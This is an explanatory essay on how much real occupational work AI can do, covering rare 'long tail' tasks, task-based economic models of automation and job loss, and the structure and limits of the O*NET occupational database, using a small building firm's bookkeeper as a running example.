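# Measuring how much of real occupational work AI can do, including rare and unusual tasks

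## Tasks, jobs and the meaning of a long tail

Forecasts of how many jobs artificial intelligence will displace usually start with a list of the tasks that people in an occupation do. The forecaster judges which tasks AI could do or speed up, then adds up the results. The forecast therefore depends on how much of the job the list covers. If a few common tasks fill most of the working year, a list of two dozen can describe the job well, and testing AI on the largest of them shows much of what it can do in that job. But the same list misses much of the work the employer pays for if a good part of the year goes to tasks that come up only once or in only one office.

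Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe every job as a bundle of tasks. Economists use this description because technology seldom takes over a whole job at once. Joshua Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that it changes who or what performs particular activities, and that a technology suited to some of an accountant's or a nurse's activities may suit others badly. How tasks are bundled also matters, because the same task can belong to many occupations. In the model in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), automating a task affects each occupation differently, depending on whether the task was among the more expert or the simpler parts of the work. An employer hires one person for the whole bundle and, as Alex Imas observes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, typically pays according to how well that person completes all of it.

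Bookkeeping is a convenient example. The US had 1,532,400 bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines, 2025 and projected 2035*. Some work for larger companies and handle one thing, such as the bills the company owes. Others keep an organisation's entire books, and the Bureau calls them full-charge bookkeepers in *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. One of these might be the only office employee of a small building firm.

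O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, has an entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* that contains 28 task statements, which are one-sentence descriptions such as "Reconcile records of bank transactions". Thirteen are core and 15 are supplemental, but supplemental tasks can still be important. Payroll is one of them, and it has the second-highest importance score of all 28. Each task statement covers a great many task instances, which are the individual occasions when someone does the task, such as reconciling a particular bank statement when a particular cheque is missing.

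### Five steps from a capability to a lost job

Public debate about AI and work confuses five claims. They are easy to distinguish using a single task as an example, such as bank reconciliation, in which the bookkeeper matches the firm's records against the bank's.

The weakest claim is that an AI system can do the task once, such as correctly reconciling one month's records. A much stronger claim is that it can do the task reliably, month after month, including when something has gone wrong. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes a 2025 test, AccountingBench, in which the New York research team Penrose Labs had AI models close the books of a real software company, using a year of its data. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Then the errors compounded, and balances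 ended up more than 15% out, or about half a million dollars. Those models are long out of date, but a one-month test would have given a misleading picture of how they performed over the year.

A system can have a high average success rate on rare tasks and still be unlikely to complete every task in one person's job without a failure. Suppose it has a 95% chance of handling each of the bookkeeper's 28 tasks acceptably, and that its failures are independent of one another. Its chance of handling all 28 acceptably is 0.95 to the power of 28, or about 24%. If failures tended to occur together, that chance would be higher, but it could never exceed the success rate on the hardest task.

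What people use AI for also differs from what it can do. They use it for drafts that they plan to check anyway, and they don't use it for some work it might do well because it can't access the data or a regulator hasn't approved it. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, suggests that both barriers may hold back adoption. Use can also be measured in more than one way. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, which surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers between August 2025 and May 2026, separates the share of an occupation's workers who use AI from the share of people doing a given task who use AI for that task. A bookkeeper who uses a chatbot to word a reminder to a late payer, but not to reconcile bank accounts, counts as a user under the first measure but not under the second for bank reconciliation.

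AI replaces labour in a task when fewer human hours go into it, but people can use AI for a task without reducing those hours. Murray (2025) reports a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie in which accountants who used generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster. The time they saved could go into more accounting. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) did find evidence of replacement in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, where demand for labour fell between 2010 and 2023 in tasks with higher AI exposure.

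A job can continue after some of its tasks are automated. A study quoted in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT, even though new AI-related tasks were widespread. Gans gives the example of an accounting clerk whose software takes over the routine entries. Fewer people are qualified for the remaining work of handling exceptions, solving problems and talking to clients, so wages can rise while employment falls. Something similar happened to travel agents. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, their employment is more than 60% below its dot-com peak, but average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of bookkeeping clerks will fall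 much less, by 5.6% between 2025 and 2035.

Exposure, the measure that most often makes headlines, comes near the start of this sequence. It is a judgement that AI could substantially speed up a task at equal quality. Imas complains that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" tend to picture 80% of it disappearing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also warned, when it introduced AI exposure categories in August 2026, that exposure does not imply job loss, productivity gains, wage effects or any probability of automation.

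### Three long tails

A distribution has a long tail when a few items are very common and many others, each rare, together make up a substantial part of the total. Kausik (2023) applied the idea to automation, arguing that a technology that handles only the common tasks, or "head", frees people to work on the tail and may raise their wages, whereas one that also handles much of the tail can lower them. A task can be rare in three senses, and evidence about one may be useless for another.

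**The worker's tail** is the set of tasks that a person rarely does. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) explains that the government survey behind the database asks workers how often they perform each task, with seven possible answers from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Our bookkeeper uses her accounting software all day but does the year-end close only once a year. Rare work can still take a lot of time. A year-end close that fills one 40-hour week uses 1.9% of a 2,080-hour working year, while a five-minute job done every working day uses about 1%. Counting how often each task is done would give the five-minute job 260 times as much weight as the close. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that bookkeepers work extra hours at the end of the fiscal year, at tax time and during audits.

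**The economy's tail** consists of tasks that take up a tiny share of the country's labour, however often individual workers do them. One of the bookkeeper's 28 statements is about comparing computer printouts with manually kept journals. If that took a thousandth of bookkeepers' time, it would occupy the equivalent of about 1,500 people in an economy of 170 million jobs. A task can also be in this tail because few people have the job. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of wind turbine technicians to grow by 29.5% and of solar installers by 36.5% over ten years, but the two together to add fewer than 15,000 jobs. Those rates imply no more than about 51,000 workers in both occupations today. If payroll took 4% of bookkeepers' time, it would absorb the work of 61,000 people. Even a turbine technician's most ordinary daily task would then take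 up less labour nationally than payroll, which a bookkeeper may do only twice a month.

Each task in the economy's long tail takes a negligible share of labour, but together these tasks take a substantial share. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) estimate in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* that the largest tenth of 8,491 tasks takes 61% of US labour input in the occupations they cover, leaving 39% for the other 7,600 or so.

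**The hidden tail** consists of the unusual cases and combinations of tasks that fall within ordinary task statements. Reconciling the bank account is routine for a bookkeeper until a customer's transfer covers two invoices minus a deduction for a cracked floor, which the foreman agreed to by phone and nobody wrote down. She resolves it because she knows to ask the foreman. If a survey asked how often she reconciles bank records, she would answer "daily", and the data would not show the unusual case. Combinations are lost in the same way. Task lists include payroll, a change of software and the year-end close as separate items, but not the work of handling all three in one week while the owner is abroad.

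The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) gives a laboratory example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Dwarkesh thought this missed the difficulty, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and the next small task in the next laboratory would need its own training. "Classify images" is a very common task description, but the local knowledge required makes this instance rare.

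Records of AI use also have a long tail. Anthropic found that the least-used 80% of task categories accounted for only 12.7% of use on its Claude.ai service. This figure reflects what people bring to a chatbot rather than how much time workers spend on each task, so a category that is rare on Claude.ai can still take up someone's whole working day.

### The two claims

One disputed claim is that a few common tasks make up most work, so testing AI on those is enough. Bouquet and Sheffi give this some support. They describe occupations as having a core and a periphery, with the three largest tasks taking about 31% of labour input on average and the five largest 46%, which is still less than half. These estimates are based on how often tasks are done and assume that all of an occupation's tasks take equally long each time, so they overstate the share of common tasks if rare ones take longer.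 The claim looks stronger for the economy as a whole, where a tenth of the tasks covers well over half the labour, than for any one worker.

The opposing claim is that jobs depend on rare tasks and that no test contains them. Dwarkesh makes the strongest version of this claim, arguing that workers do a hundred things a day that require judgement and context learned on the job, that these things vary by person and by day, and that no predefined set of skills can automate even one job. Silicon Continent makes a related point about management, which is that every project produces thousands of situations not anticipated in any contract, and someone with authority has to settle them. Tawil, in a map of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment, lists edge cases among the reasons to expect reliable AI work to be more than ten years away. Many economic models build in the underlying intuition by assuming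 that production requires every task to be done, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains.

The size of the tail does not settle their disagreement. A system that had mastered the common tasks could handle even a thick tail if it could work out the rare tasks from the files and a few questions. Dwarkesh's argument rests on the premise that the models of 2025 lacked this ability, but later models could have it. Conversely, even a very thin tail could keep a person in their job if it included an essential task that only they could do.

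Much also depends on whether an employer can cheaply separate the rare work from the rest of the job. If one bookkeeper can handle the odd cases from ten building firms, nine may lose their jobs even though there are as many kinds of odd case as before. Silicon Continent calls a bundle of tasks weak when such separation is cheap, and counts clerical bookkeeping as weak and the accountant's job as strong. It also reports that separation was expensive at a Chinese customer service firm, because nobody could tell in advance which calls would turn delicate and a manager judged that constant switching between AI and human agents would cost too much. The building firm's bookkeeper seems to fall somewhere between. A remote colleague could learn to do her year-end close but would find it harder to learn about the cracked floor.

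If tasks are described in enough detail, every instance is unique, and it is true by definition that no test contains the work. A rare instance supports the claim that tests miss real work only if its unusual features change what a competent person would have to do.

Records of working time showing that most hours go to a few tasks would support the first claim. The support would be stronger if AI systems that do well on common tasks did about as well on rare ones drawn at random. Evidence that firms had automated the common work, pooled what was left and employed fewer people would be stronger still. A steep drop in AI success on rare or local work that takes a person no longer than common work would support the second claim, as would firms finding that they needed the same people after automating most of a job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an employee of the research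 group tried a version of the direct test by giving AI agents three tasks that people there had done. The employee picked tasks that mattered to the job and should be relatively hard for AI, which is a sensible way to look for bottlenecks but doesn't give a good estimate of average success on rare work.

Most of the available evidence is less direct. Government surveys record which tasks workers do and how often, and economists estimate concentration from the answers. Researchers use human raters and language models to estimate which tasks AI could speed up, and chat logs and worker surveys to find where people already use it. They also test AI systems on tasks they write from occupational lists or take from professionals' past projects. Employment and wage records can then be used to check whether any of these measures identified the jobs that shrank.

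## How economic models turn task automation into job loss

Forecasting job losses from this evidence requires a theory of what employers do with the work left to people. If an employer automates half the tasks in a job, it might keep half the staff, or keep everyone and sell more. Economists have built models in which either can happen. Some of these models omit rare and awkward tasks, while in others the result depends on them.

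### Routine work and the task model

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the procedure well enough to write it down. The distinction has little to do with how common a task is. Driving through city traffic and reading messy handwriting on a cheque were common in 2003, but both counted as nonroutine. Much of a bookkeeper's year-end close is routine because it follows fixed rules, even though it happens only once a year.

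Their model has two kinds of work. If L_R is the amount of routine labour, L_N the amount of nonroutine labour and C the amount of computing, output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of nonroutine work. The formula adds routine labour and computing together, so either can replace the other, and nobody will pay more for routine work than for the computing that does the same thing. It multiplies their total by nonroutine labour, so cheap computing makes nonroutine workers more productive. With β at one half, halving the price of computing halves the pay for a unit of routine work and doubles the pay for a unit of nonroutine work. Workers who can do both then move towards the nonroutine kind.

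Autor and colleagues tested this on US job descriptions and employment records from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s onwards, labour moved out of routine tasks and into nonroutine analytic and interactive ones, mostly in industries that computerised quickly. The shift was small in the 1960s, before computers had spread, as one would expect if computers caused it. Task changes within occupations accounted for almost half of the estimated effect on demand for college-educated workers, and a forecaster who held each occupation's task list fixed would have missed them.

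Machine learning has since removed the need to write the rules down, so the 2003 boundary no longer marks what machines can do. The idea of dividing tasks between people and machines has held up better. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) replaces the two categories with a continuous range of tasks, ordered from those where machines have the greatest cost advantage to those where people do. Capital does every task up to a threshold, labour does the rest, and automation moves the threshold further along the range.

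Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each receiving an equal and fixed share of spending, and people do 60 of them. Machines then take over six of those 60. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 54% (the displacement effect), which would cut total pay by 10% if nothing else changed. But production is now cheaper, and the extra output raises demand for the 54 tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Output would have to grow by 11% for total pay to recover. If machines do the six tasks 30% more cheaply than people did, overall costs fall by only about 2%. With 2% more output, total pay would still be roughly 8% lower. Automation that is barely cheaper than human labour is therefore the worst for workers, because it displaces them without raising output much.

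Technology also creates tasks in which people have the advantage, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. In the example, six such tasks would bring labour's share back up to 57%. They attribute slower US employment growth over three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

*Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) compares 500 groups of US workers, defined by characteristics such as age, gender and race, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours of work per adult fell by 8.2%. A 10% gain in new tasks was associated with 8.5% higher relative wages and 26% more hours. Because these figures compare groups with each other, they would miss any gain shared by all 500, such as cheaper production raising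 demand for everyone's labour. They therefore don't imply that automating 10% of all work would cut total hours by 8.2%.

The task model does not specify whether machines take over common tasks before rare ones. It orders tasks by how much they cost to automate, and a rare task can fall anywhere in that order.

### Weak links

In the example with 100 tasks, a machine's mistakes in one task don't affect the value of the others, but in real work they often do. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, accounts for this by multiplying the qualities of the tasks together. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's description of the extreme case, in which the failure of any one step makes the entire process fail.

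As with the bookkeeper's 28 tasks, small failure rates add up quickly. An AI system with an independent 95% chance of success at each of 20 tasks has only about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.7% success rate on each task. A difference of less than five percentage points in test scores can therefore matter a great deal to an employer who needs all 20 tasks done.

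The same multiplication can make the remaining workers more valuable as AI improves. Suppose AI does 19 of 20 tasks and a person does the last one perfectly. If AI succeeds at each task 95% of the time, it gets all 19 right 38% of the time, and the person's work is wasted the rest of the time. If AI succeeds at each task 99% of the time, it gets all 19 right 83% of the time. The person does the same work, but it leads to a usable result more than twice as often.

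*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also accounts for the worker's time. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. If five tasks remain and the extra time improves each by 5%, their product rises by 28%. Labour income can therefore rise when a firm automates part of a job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up the risk task by task, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. Gans adds that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible prospect, because the firm then has an alternative to the worker.

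Most work lies somewhere between the O-ring extreme and a world in which more of one task easily makes up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution measures where it lies, and is lower when tasks are poorer substitutes for one another. If AI makes 90% of work free and unlimited, while the same people go on doing the same amount of the other 10%, the standard formula implies that output can rise tenfold with an elasticity of 0.5, but by no more than 78% with an elasticity of 0.2. The same remaining 10% can therefore be a mild bottleneck or a severe one. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, uses a single constant for how human and AI labour complement each other, but acknowledges that the real patterns are probably much richer and will change over time. A single constant can't capture differences between tasks at the building firm, where a missed payroll would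 stop work but a late reminder letter wouldn't.

### Chains of neighbouring tasks

The O-ring calculation assumes that nobody catches AI's mistakes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer and four co-authors, includes the time spent catching them. In its model, a job is a sequence of steps, all of which the firm needs. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result, prompting and checking again until it is right. If each round of prompting and checking takes time t and AI succeeds with probability q, the expected time to complete the step with AI is t/q.

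The firm can also have AI do several neighbouring steps in a row, with a person checking only the last. The authors call such a run a chain. It saves checks, but every step in it has to succeed, so its expected time is the last step's checking time divided by the product of all the success probabilities. They give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI once | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, step on its own |
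|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides on each step separately, only step 3 is worth giving to AI, and the job takes 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three steps in a chain, the expected time falls to 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The firm therefore gives step 2 to AI even though AI fails at it 70% of the time.

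A task that is hard for AI can therefore be automated because of the tasks next to it, but it can also prevent those tasks from being automated. In another example, two of four steps are fairly easy for AI and two are hard. When the easy steps are side by side, the firm chains them and total time falls from 28 to 24.2. When a hard step separates them, the firm does everything by hand. The February 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives teaching as an example. A lecturer's preparation forms one block that AI could do in a single run, but a tutor's preparation is interspersed with student interaction.

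The result depends on the final check revealing any earlier mistake and on each new attempt having an independent chance of success. Neither condition holds for the payment with the deduction for the cracked floor. The bookkeeper's accounts can look right even when the deduction is in the wrong place, and an AI system that has no record of the foreman's phone call will probably fail on the tenth attempt for the same reason as on the first. The model seems better suited to work where mistakes are visible than to rare tasks where they stay hidden.

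Improvements in AI can also have little effect for a while and then a large one. In an example with two steps, the firm uses no AI until AI quality reaches 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. It then gives AI the easy step, and at about 0.92 it gives AI both steps. Extrapolating from the firm's behaviour between those two points would miss the second change.

Testing the theory required knowing the order in which people do tasks, which O*NET doesn't record. GPT-5-mini, a language model, was used to put each occupation's tasks in order. A second source was a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes whose steps practitioners had listed in sequence. Human ratings supplied each task's exposure, and Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude showed which tasks people used AI for. Each step in the business catalogue was given the labels of the most similar O*NET task, but many steps had no good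 match.

If firms chain steps together, the tasks AI executes should come in runs. They do, but the runs are short, averaging 1.45 tasks in the O*NET data and 1.16 steps in the business catalogue. Both averages are higher than random shuffling would produce. Chaining should also make a task more likely to go to AI if the tasks next to it do. After controls for the type of occupation or activity, the probability that AI executed a task was four to six percentage points higher when it also executed the task immediately before or after, a sizeable difference given that AI executes only 13% of O*NET tasks. Whether AI executed a task two places away made no clear difference.

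The theory also implies lower AI use where the exposed tasks are scattered through the workflow. The February version reported this pattern for O*NET occupations. In the October 2026 version, the effect is clear in the business catalogue but too small to distinguish from zero in O*NET. According to the paper, practitioners supplied the task order for the catalogue, while a language model supplied it for O*NET.

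Nobody observed a chain in any of these tests. The data show which kinds of task come up in chatbot conversations. Neighbouring tasks may both come up because they are similar, like drafting a report and editing it. The findings fit the theory, but they would also fit workers handing AI one writing task at a time and checking each result.

Over a longer period, a firm can also change which tasks make up each job. In the model, the firm pays a worker for every skill the job requires during every hour of work, even hours spent on chores, so it has a reason to split jobs up. But when a job is split, one worker must spend time briefing the next. A professor wipes the board at a professor's rate of pay because finding someone else in the middle of a lecture would cost more. AI can reduce both the skill a job requires and the time a briefing takes, and the model doesn't predict whether jobs will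 become broader or narrower. It therefore doesn't settle whether the building firm could pay for outside help with its unusual cases instead of employing a bookkeeper.

### Workers with different skills

*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) treats each job as a fixed bundle of tasks and lets workers differ in their skill at each task. In the model, everyone in an occupation must do all of its tasks, including the ones they are bad at. When a machine takes over a task, workers spread the freed time proportionally across the remaining tasks.

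In a simplified example, an office job is 60% processing documents and 40% dealing with customers, and pay is the average of a worker's skill scores, weighted by those shares. One clerk scores 10 for documents and 4 for customers, and so earns 7.6. A colleague with the reverse scores earns 6.4. When software takes over the documents, the clerk's pay falls to 4 and the colleague's rises to 10, ignoring any change in the value of the job as a whole. The clerk would then do better to leave.

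Estimating real workers' skills is harder because nobody records them task by task. Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time among them. They combined these estimates with data on wages and job choices from a US survey, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979. For example, if a person has worked as a software engineer and as an economist, their wage as an engineer indicates how well they code. Economists both code and write, so the person's wage as an economist then indicates how well they write.

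In one projection for language models, office workers who specialise in processing information leave their occupations and lose pay. Those who are better at coordination or dealing with customers stay and gain. The largest gains go to people who move into office jobs they had avoided because of the information processing. The average wage in an exposed occupation can therefore rise while many of the people who used to work there become worse off.

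Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so they project who gains and loses but not how many jobs remain. Their categories are also too broad to show unusual work. For example, the bookkeeper's call to the foreman would presumably count as some form of communication, along with thousands of easier calls.

### Kausik's race between automation and new niches

Kausik (2023), in *Long Tails, Automation and Labor*, built a long tail of tasks into the model. He ranks every task in the economy by the value of its output, largest first. A task's position in the list, as a fraction of its length, is r, so r = 0.1 marks the end of the top tenth. The tasks up to r produce a share r^n of all output, where n is a constant. If n is 1, every task produces the same amount. A smaller n means that more of the output comes from the top of the list, and with n = 0.5 the top tenth produces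 32%.

Automation starts at the top of the list and has so far reached position a. Machines produce a share a^n of output, and people produce the remaining 1 − a^n. Innovation in automation moves the frontier down the list, adding σ to a each year. At the same time, consumers want new niche products and the work of making them lengthens the list, while some old tasks become obsolete. Every existing position shrinks as a fraction of the new list at a rate δ, which takes aδ away from a each year. Together these give

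da/dt = σ − aδ.

When a is small, the first term is larger and automation spreads. As a grows, new tasks offset more of each year's progress, until the two terms cancel at a = σ/δ. If δ is constant and a starts at a₀, the path is

a(t) = σ/δ + (a₀ − σ/δ)e^(−δt),

and labour's share of output approaches 1 − (σ/δ)^n. That limit is above zero as long as σ is smaller than δ. Machines can eventually do any particular task in this model, and people keep a share only because new tasks continue to arrive.

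Kausik fitted the formula to US wages and salaries as a share of gross domestic income from 1948 to 2021. The typical error was 2.4%, and the implied long-run labour share was about 37%. The paper gives n as 0.0868 for this fit, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, since 0.868 gives a long-run share of 37% and 0.0868 would give one below 5%. For a second fit, Kausik built a measure of labour's share from median earnings, GDP per head, unemployment and labour-force participation. With parameters estimated on data from 1979 to 2001, the formula predicted the following 22 years with a typical error of 3.4% and implied a long-run share of about 19%.

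Predicting years the model wasn't fitted to is a fair test, but an easy one when the series changes slowly. The two long-run figures also differ by a factor of two. The model treats all non-labour income as the result of automation, although some of it is rent on land or profit from market power.

The fitted curve is surprisingly flat for a model of long tails. With n = 0.868, the top tenth of tasks produces about 14% of output, compared with 10% if all tasks were equal. Bouquet and Sheffi's estimate that the largest tenth takes 61% of labour input would correspond to an n of about 0.21. They measured labour rather than output, so their figure can't replace Kausik's, but it can be used to test how sensitive the results are to n. Changing n to 0.21 in the first fit, and nothing else, would cut the long-run labour share from 37% to 11%. The number of tasks machines do also can't be worked out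 from the long-run labour share alone. A share of 37% is consistent with machines doing 58% of tasks if n is 0.868, but only 11% if n is 0.21.

These fits don't test the assumption that automation proceeds from common tasks to rare ones. Labour's share would be the same if machines took over tasks in any other order, provided they covered the same amount of output. The best argument for the assumption is that automating a task has a fixed cost. If automating a task costs $1 million and saves a fifth of its annual labour cost, a firm that wants its money back within a year will automate only tasks on which it spends at least $5 million a year in labour. This reasonably describes industrial robots and custom software. But if a general-purpose AI system can take on a new task for $1,000 worth of instructions and testing, the minimum falls to $5,000, and the size of a task matters much less than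 whether the system can do it.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports on a model by Pascual Restrepo in which tasks are automated in order of their importance to economic growth. The model assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do essentially all human work. Computing power goes to the work that growth depends on, such as energy and science, and machines eventually do all of it. They may never take over hospitality or customer support, because the computing power would be worth more elsewhere. Many people could therefore keep their present jobs, but labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows.

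*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that rare cases create lasting work. People check AI output, handle exceptions and write standards, which builds up a stock of dependable AI capability. This stock wears out as tasks change and new edge cases appear, so someone has to keep rebuilding it. The paper estimates that 5–7% of labour would go to this work in the long run, assuming that only human labour can do the rebuilding. If AI systems learned to find and resolve new edge cases themselves, this source of work could disappear.

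### From a surviving tail to a headcount

If part of a job stays with people, the occupation continues to exist, but it may employ far fewer of them. Suppose AI takes over a fraction s of the labour in an occupation at no cost, so that each unit of output needs only 1 − s as much labour as before. If labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price also falls to 1 − s of its old level. The increase in sales depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. With a constant elasticity, sales grow by a factor of (1 − s)^(−ε). Employment is the labour per unit multiplied by the number of units, so it changes by a factor of

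(1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−ε) = (1 − s)^(1 − ε).

The table gives employment afterwards as a percentage of employment before.

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | 50% of labour automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 141% | 316% | 1,000% |

Gans quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that if 90% of a job is automated, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In this model, that happens when the elasticity is exactly 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the number of bookkeeping clerks in the country would fall from 1.53 million to about 485,000, even though people would still do all the rare tasks.

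An elasticity of 1 preserves employment only when labour is the sole cost. If wages are half the cost of a service, automating 90% of the labour lowers the price to 55% of what it was. Sales then rise by 82% at an elasticity of 1, and employment falls to 18% of its former level. Keeping everyone employed would require an elasticity of almost 4. Employment would fall further if the AI cost money to run or if firms kept part of the saving as profit.

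A building firm needs one set of books however cheap bookkeeping becomes, which suggests that demand for bookkeeping has a low price elasticity, although lower prices might attract small businesses that now do without it. Suppose demand doesn't change, AI does 90% of the work, and ten building firms each employ a full-time bookkeeper. If the firms pool the unusual cases that AI leaves over, they need one full-time bookkeeper between them. If they can't, all ten bookkeepers might keep their positions, with about four hours of work a week each.

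## Surveys that list what workers do

A forecaster predicting whether ten building firms could share one bookkeeper needs a record of what bookkeepers do, to work out how much of it AI would leave for people. Most researchers get this record from O*NET. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, looked closely at 19 studies of AI's effects on work, 16 of which used O*NET data.

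*Where can AI be used?* (2026) points out that governments build occupational databases such as O*NET mostly to inform people who are looking for work or planning careers. O*NET's 28 sentences about bookkeepers can give a school leaver a good idea of what they do, but may be a poor basis for estimating what fraction of the work a machine could take over.

### What the database contains

Version 30.2 of O*NET has 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation. Putka and colleagues say O*NET covers over 57,000 kinds of job, so about 60 kinds share each occupation's task list on average.

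The US government used to publish a much longer list. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) compares O*NET with its predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. The 1977 edition of the dictionary yielded 114,873 task descriptions for 12,374 occupations, while a 2018 version of O*NET yielded 20,024 for 974. O*NET has more tasks per occupation (21 on average, compared with nine) but covers far fewer occupations. Many of the old entries described narrow factory jobs with similar tasks, so the fall in the number of descriptions overstates the loss of information.

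Task statements are specific to an occupation, which makes it hard to compare a bookkeeper with a nurse. O*NET therefore groups them into about 2,000 detailed work activities, then into 332 intermediate activities and 41 general ones, such as "getting information". Researchers who compare occupations often use the broader groups, but these lose detail, since each intermediate activity covers more than 50 task statements on average.

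### One statement, from survey to database

Human factors engineers design equipment and workplaces to suit the people who use them. One of their task statements begins "Collect data through direct observation of work activities" and also includes watching tests.

Analysts write the list of tasks before the survey, and respondents go through it line by line. Bouquet and Sheffi explain that respondents first say whether they do each task. Those who do it then choose one of seven frequency answers and rate the task's importance from 1 to 5.

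For most occupations, the O*NET programme randomly samples workplaces likely to employ people in the occupation, then randomly samples workers there. This works badly for small or scattered occupations, so the programme asks experts about those instead. The experts may have supervised or taught the work as well as done it. Twenty people supplied the information on the human factors statement, and O*NET's *Task Statements* lists the source as "Occupational Expert".

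The programme then uses their answers to classify each task. A task is core if at least 67% of respondents consider it relevant and its average importance is at least 3. All other tasks are supplemental. At least 14 of the 20 experts had to consider the human factors statement relevant for it to count as core, so one person's answer can change how a task is classified.

This rule explains why payroll is a supplemental task for bookkeepers despite having the second-highest importance score on their list. Its importance is well above the threshold, so it must have failed on relevance, meaning that fewer than 67% of respondents do payroll. Those who do it consider it very important, but a researcher who kept only core tasks would drop it.

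The database stores the human factors statement as a single row with an occupation code, a task number, the wording, the label "Core", the number of respondents, the source and a date, August 2024. Other files hold the average importance and the percentage of respondents who chose each frequency.

These averages hide differences between workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that O*NET describes jobs only at the occupation level. If half of all bookkeepers do payroll and half handle insurance claims, the database doesn't show whether the same people do both. The same percentages describe the building firm's bookkeeper, who does nearly everything, and clerks who only process invoices.

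### New tasks and old entries

Respondents can also write in tasks that the list omits. Analysts review these suggestions and publish some in a separate file of emerging tasks, each marked as new or as a revision of an existing statement. An emerging task has no frequency or importance rating until a later questionnaire includes it, so it can't be included in calculations weighted by those ratings.

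Write-ins are more likely to reveal a new task that many workers do than one that few do. If one worker in 50 does a task, a random sample of 20 workers has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of including nobody who does it. Someone who does it must also remember it at the end of a long questionnaire and think it worth mentioning. The bookkeeper might write in "resolve disputed payments", but probably not the deduction for the cracked floor.

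O*NET collects data continuously, a few occupations at a time. At 100 occupations a year, covering all 923 would take more than nine years. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) criticises O*NET for infrequent updates and small samples. *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* (Brookings, 2026) similarly criticises labour statistics in general, which can miss jobs that new technologies create.

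Task descriptions can also be older than their dates suggest. According to O*NET, a task's date shows when its data were last updated, which can mean new ratings for old wording. One bookkeeping task, comparing computer printouts with manually kept journals, seems to describe an office of several decades ago. A worker who reconciles two software systems might still call it relevant, and the old wording would then remain after the next survey.

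### Sources built in other ways

Other surveys preserve the differences between workers that O*NET averages away. For the Occupational Requirements Survey, Bureau of Labor Statistics interviewers ask employers about particular jobs and record the tasks as text. *Work from Home* (Nestoriak and Oh, 2026) used a language model to sort these descriptions into O*NET's standard work activities and found meaningful differences in tasks between jobs in the same occupation. In this survey, the building firm's bookkeeper and an invoice clerk at a large company would have separate descriptions. But employers may not know about the bookkeeper's calls to the foreman, and sorting the descriptions into O*NET's categories removes some of the detail that made them valuable.

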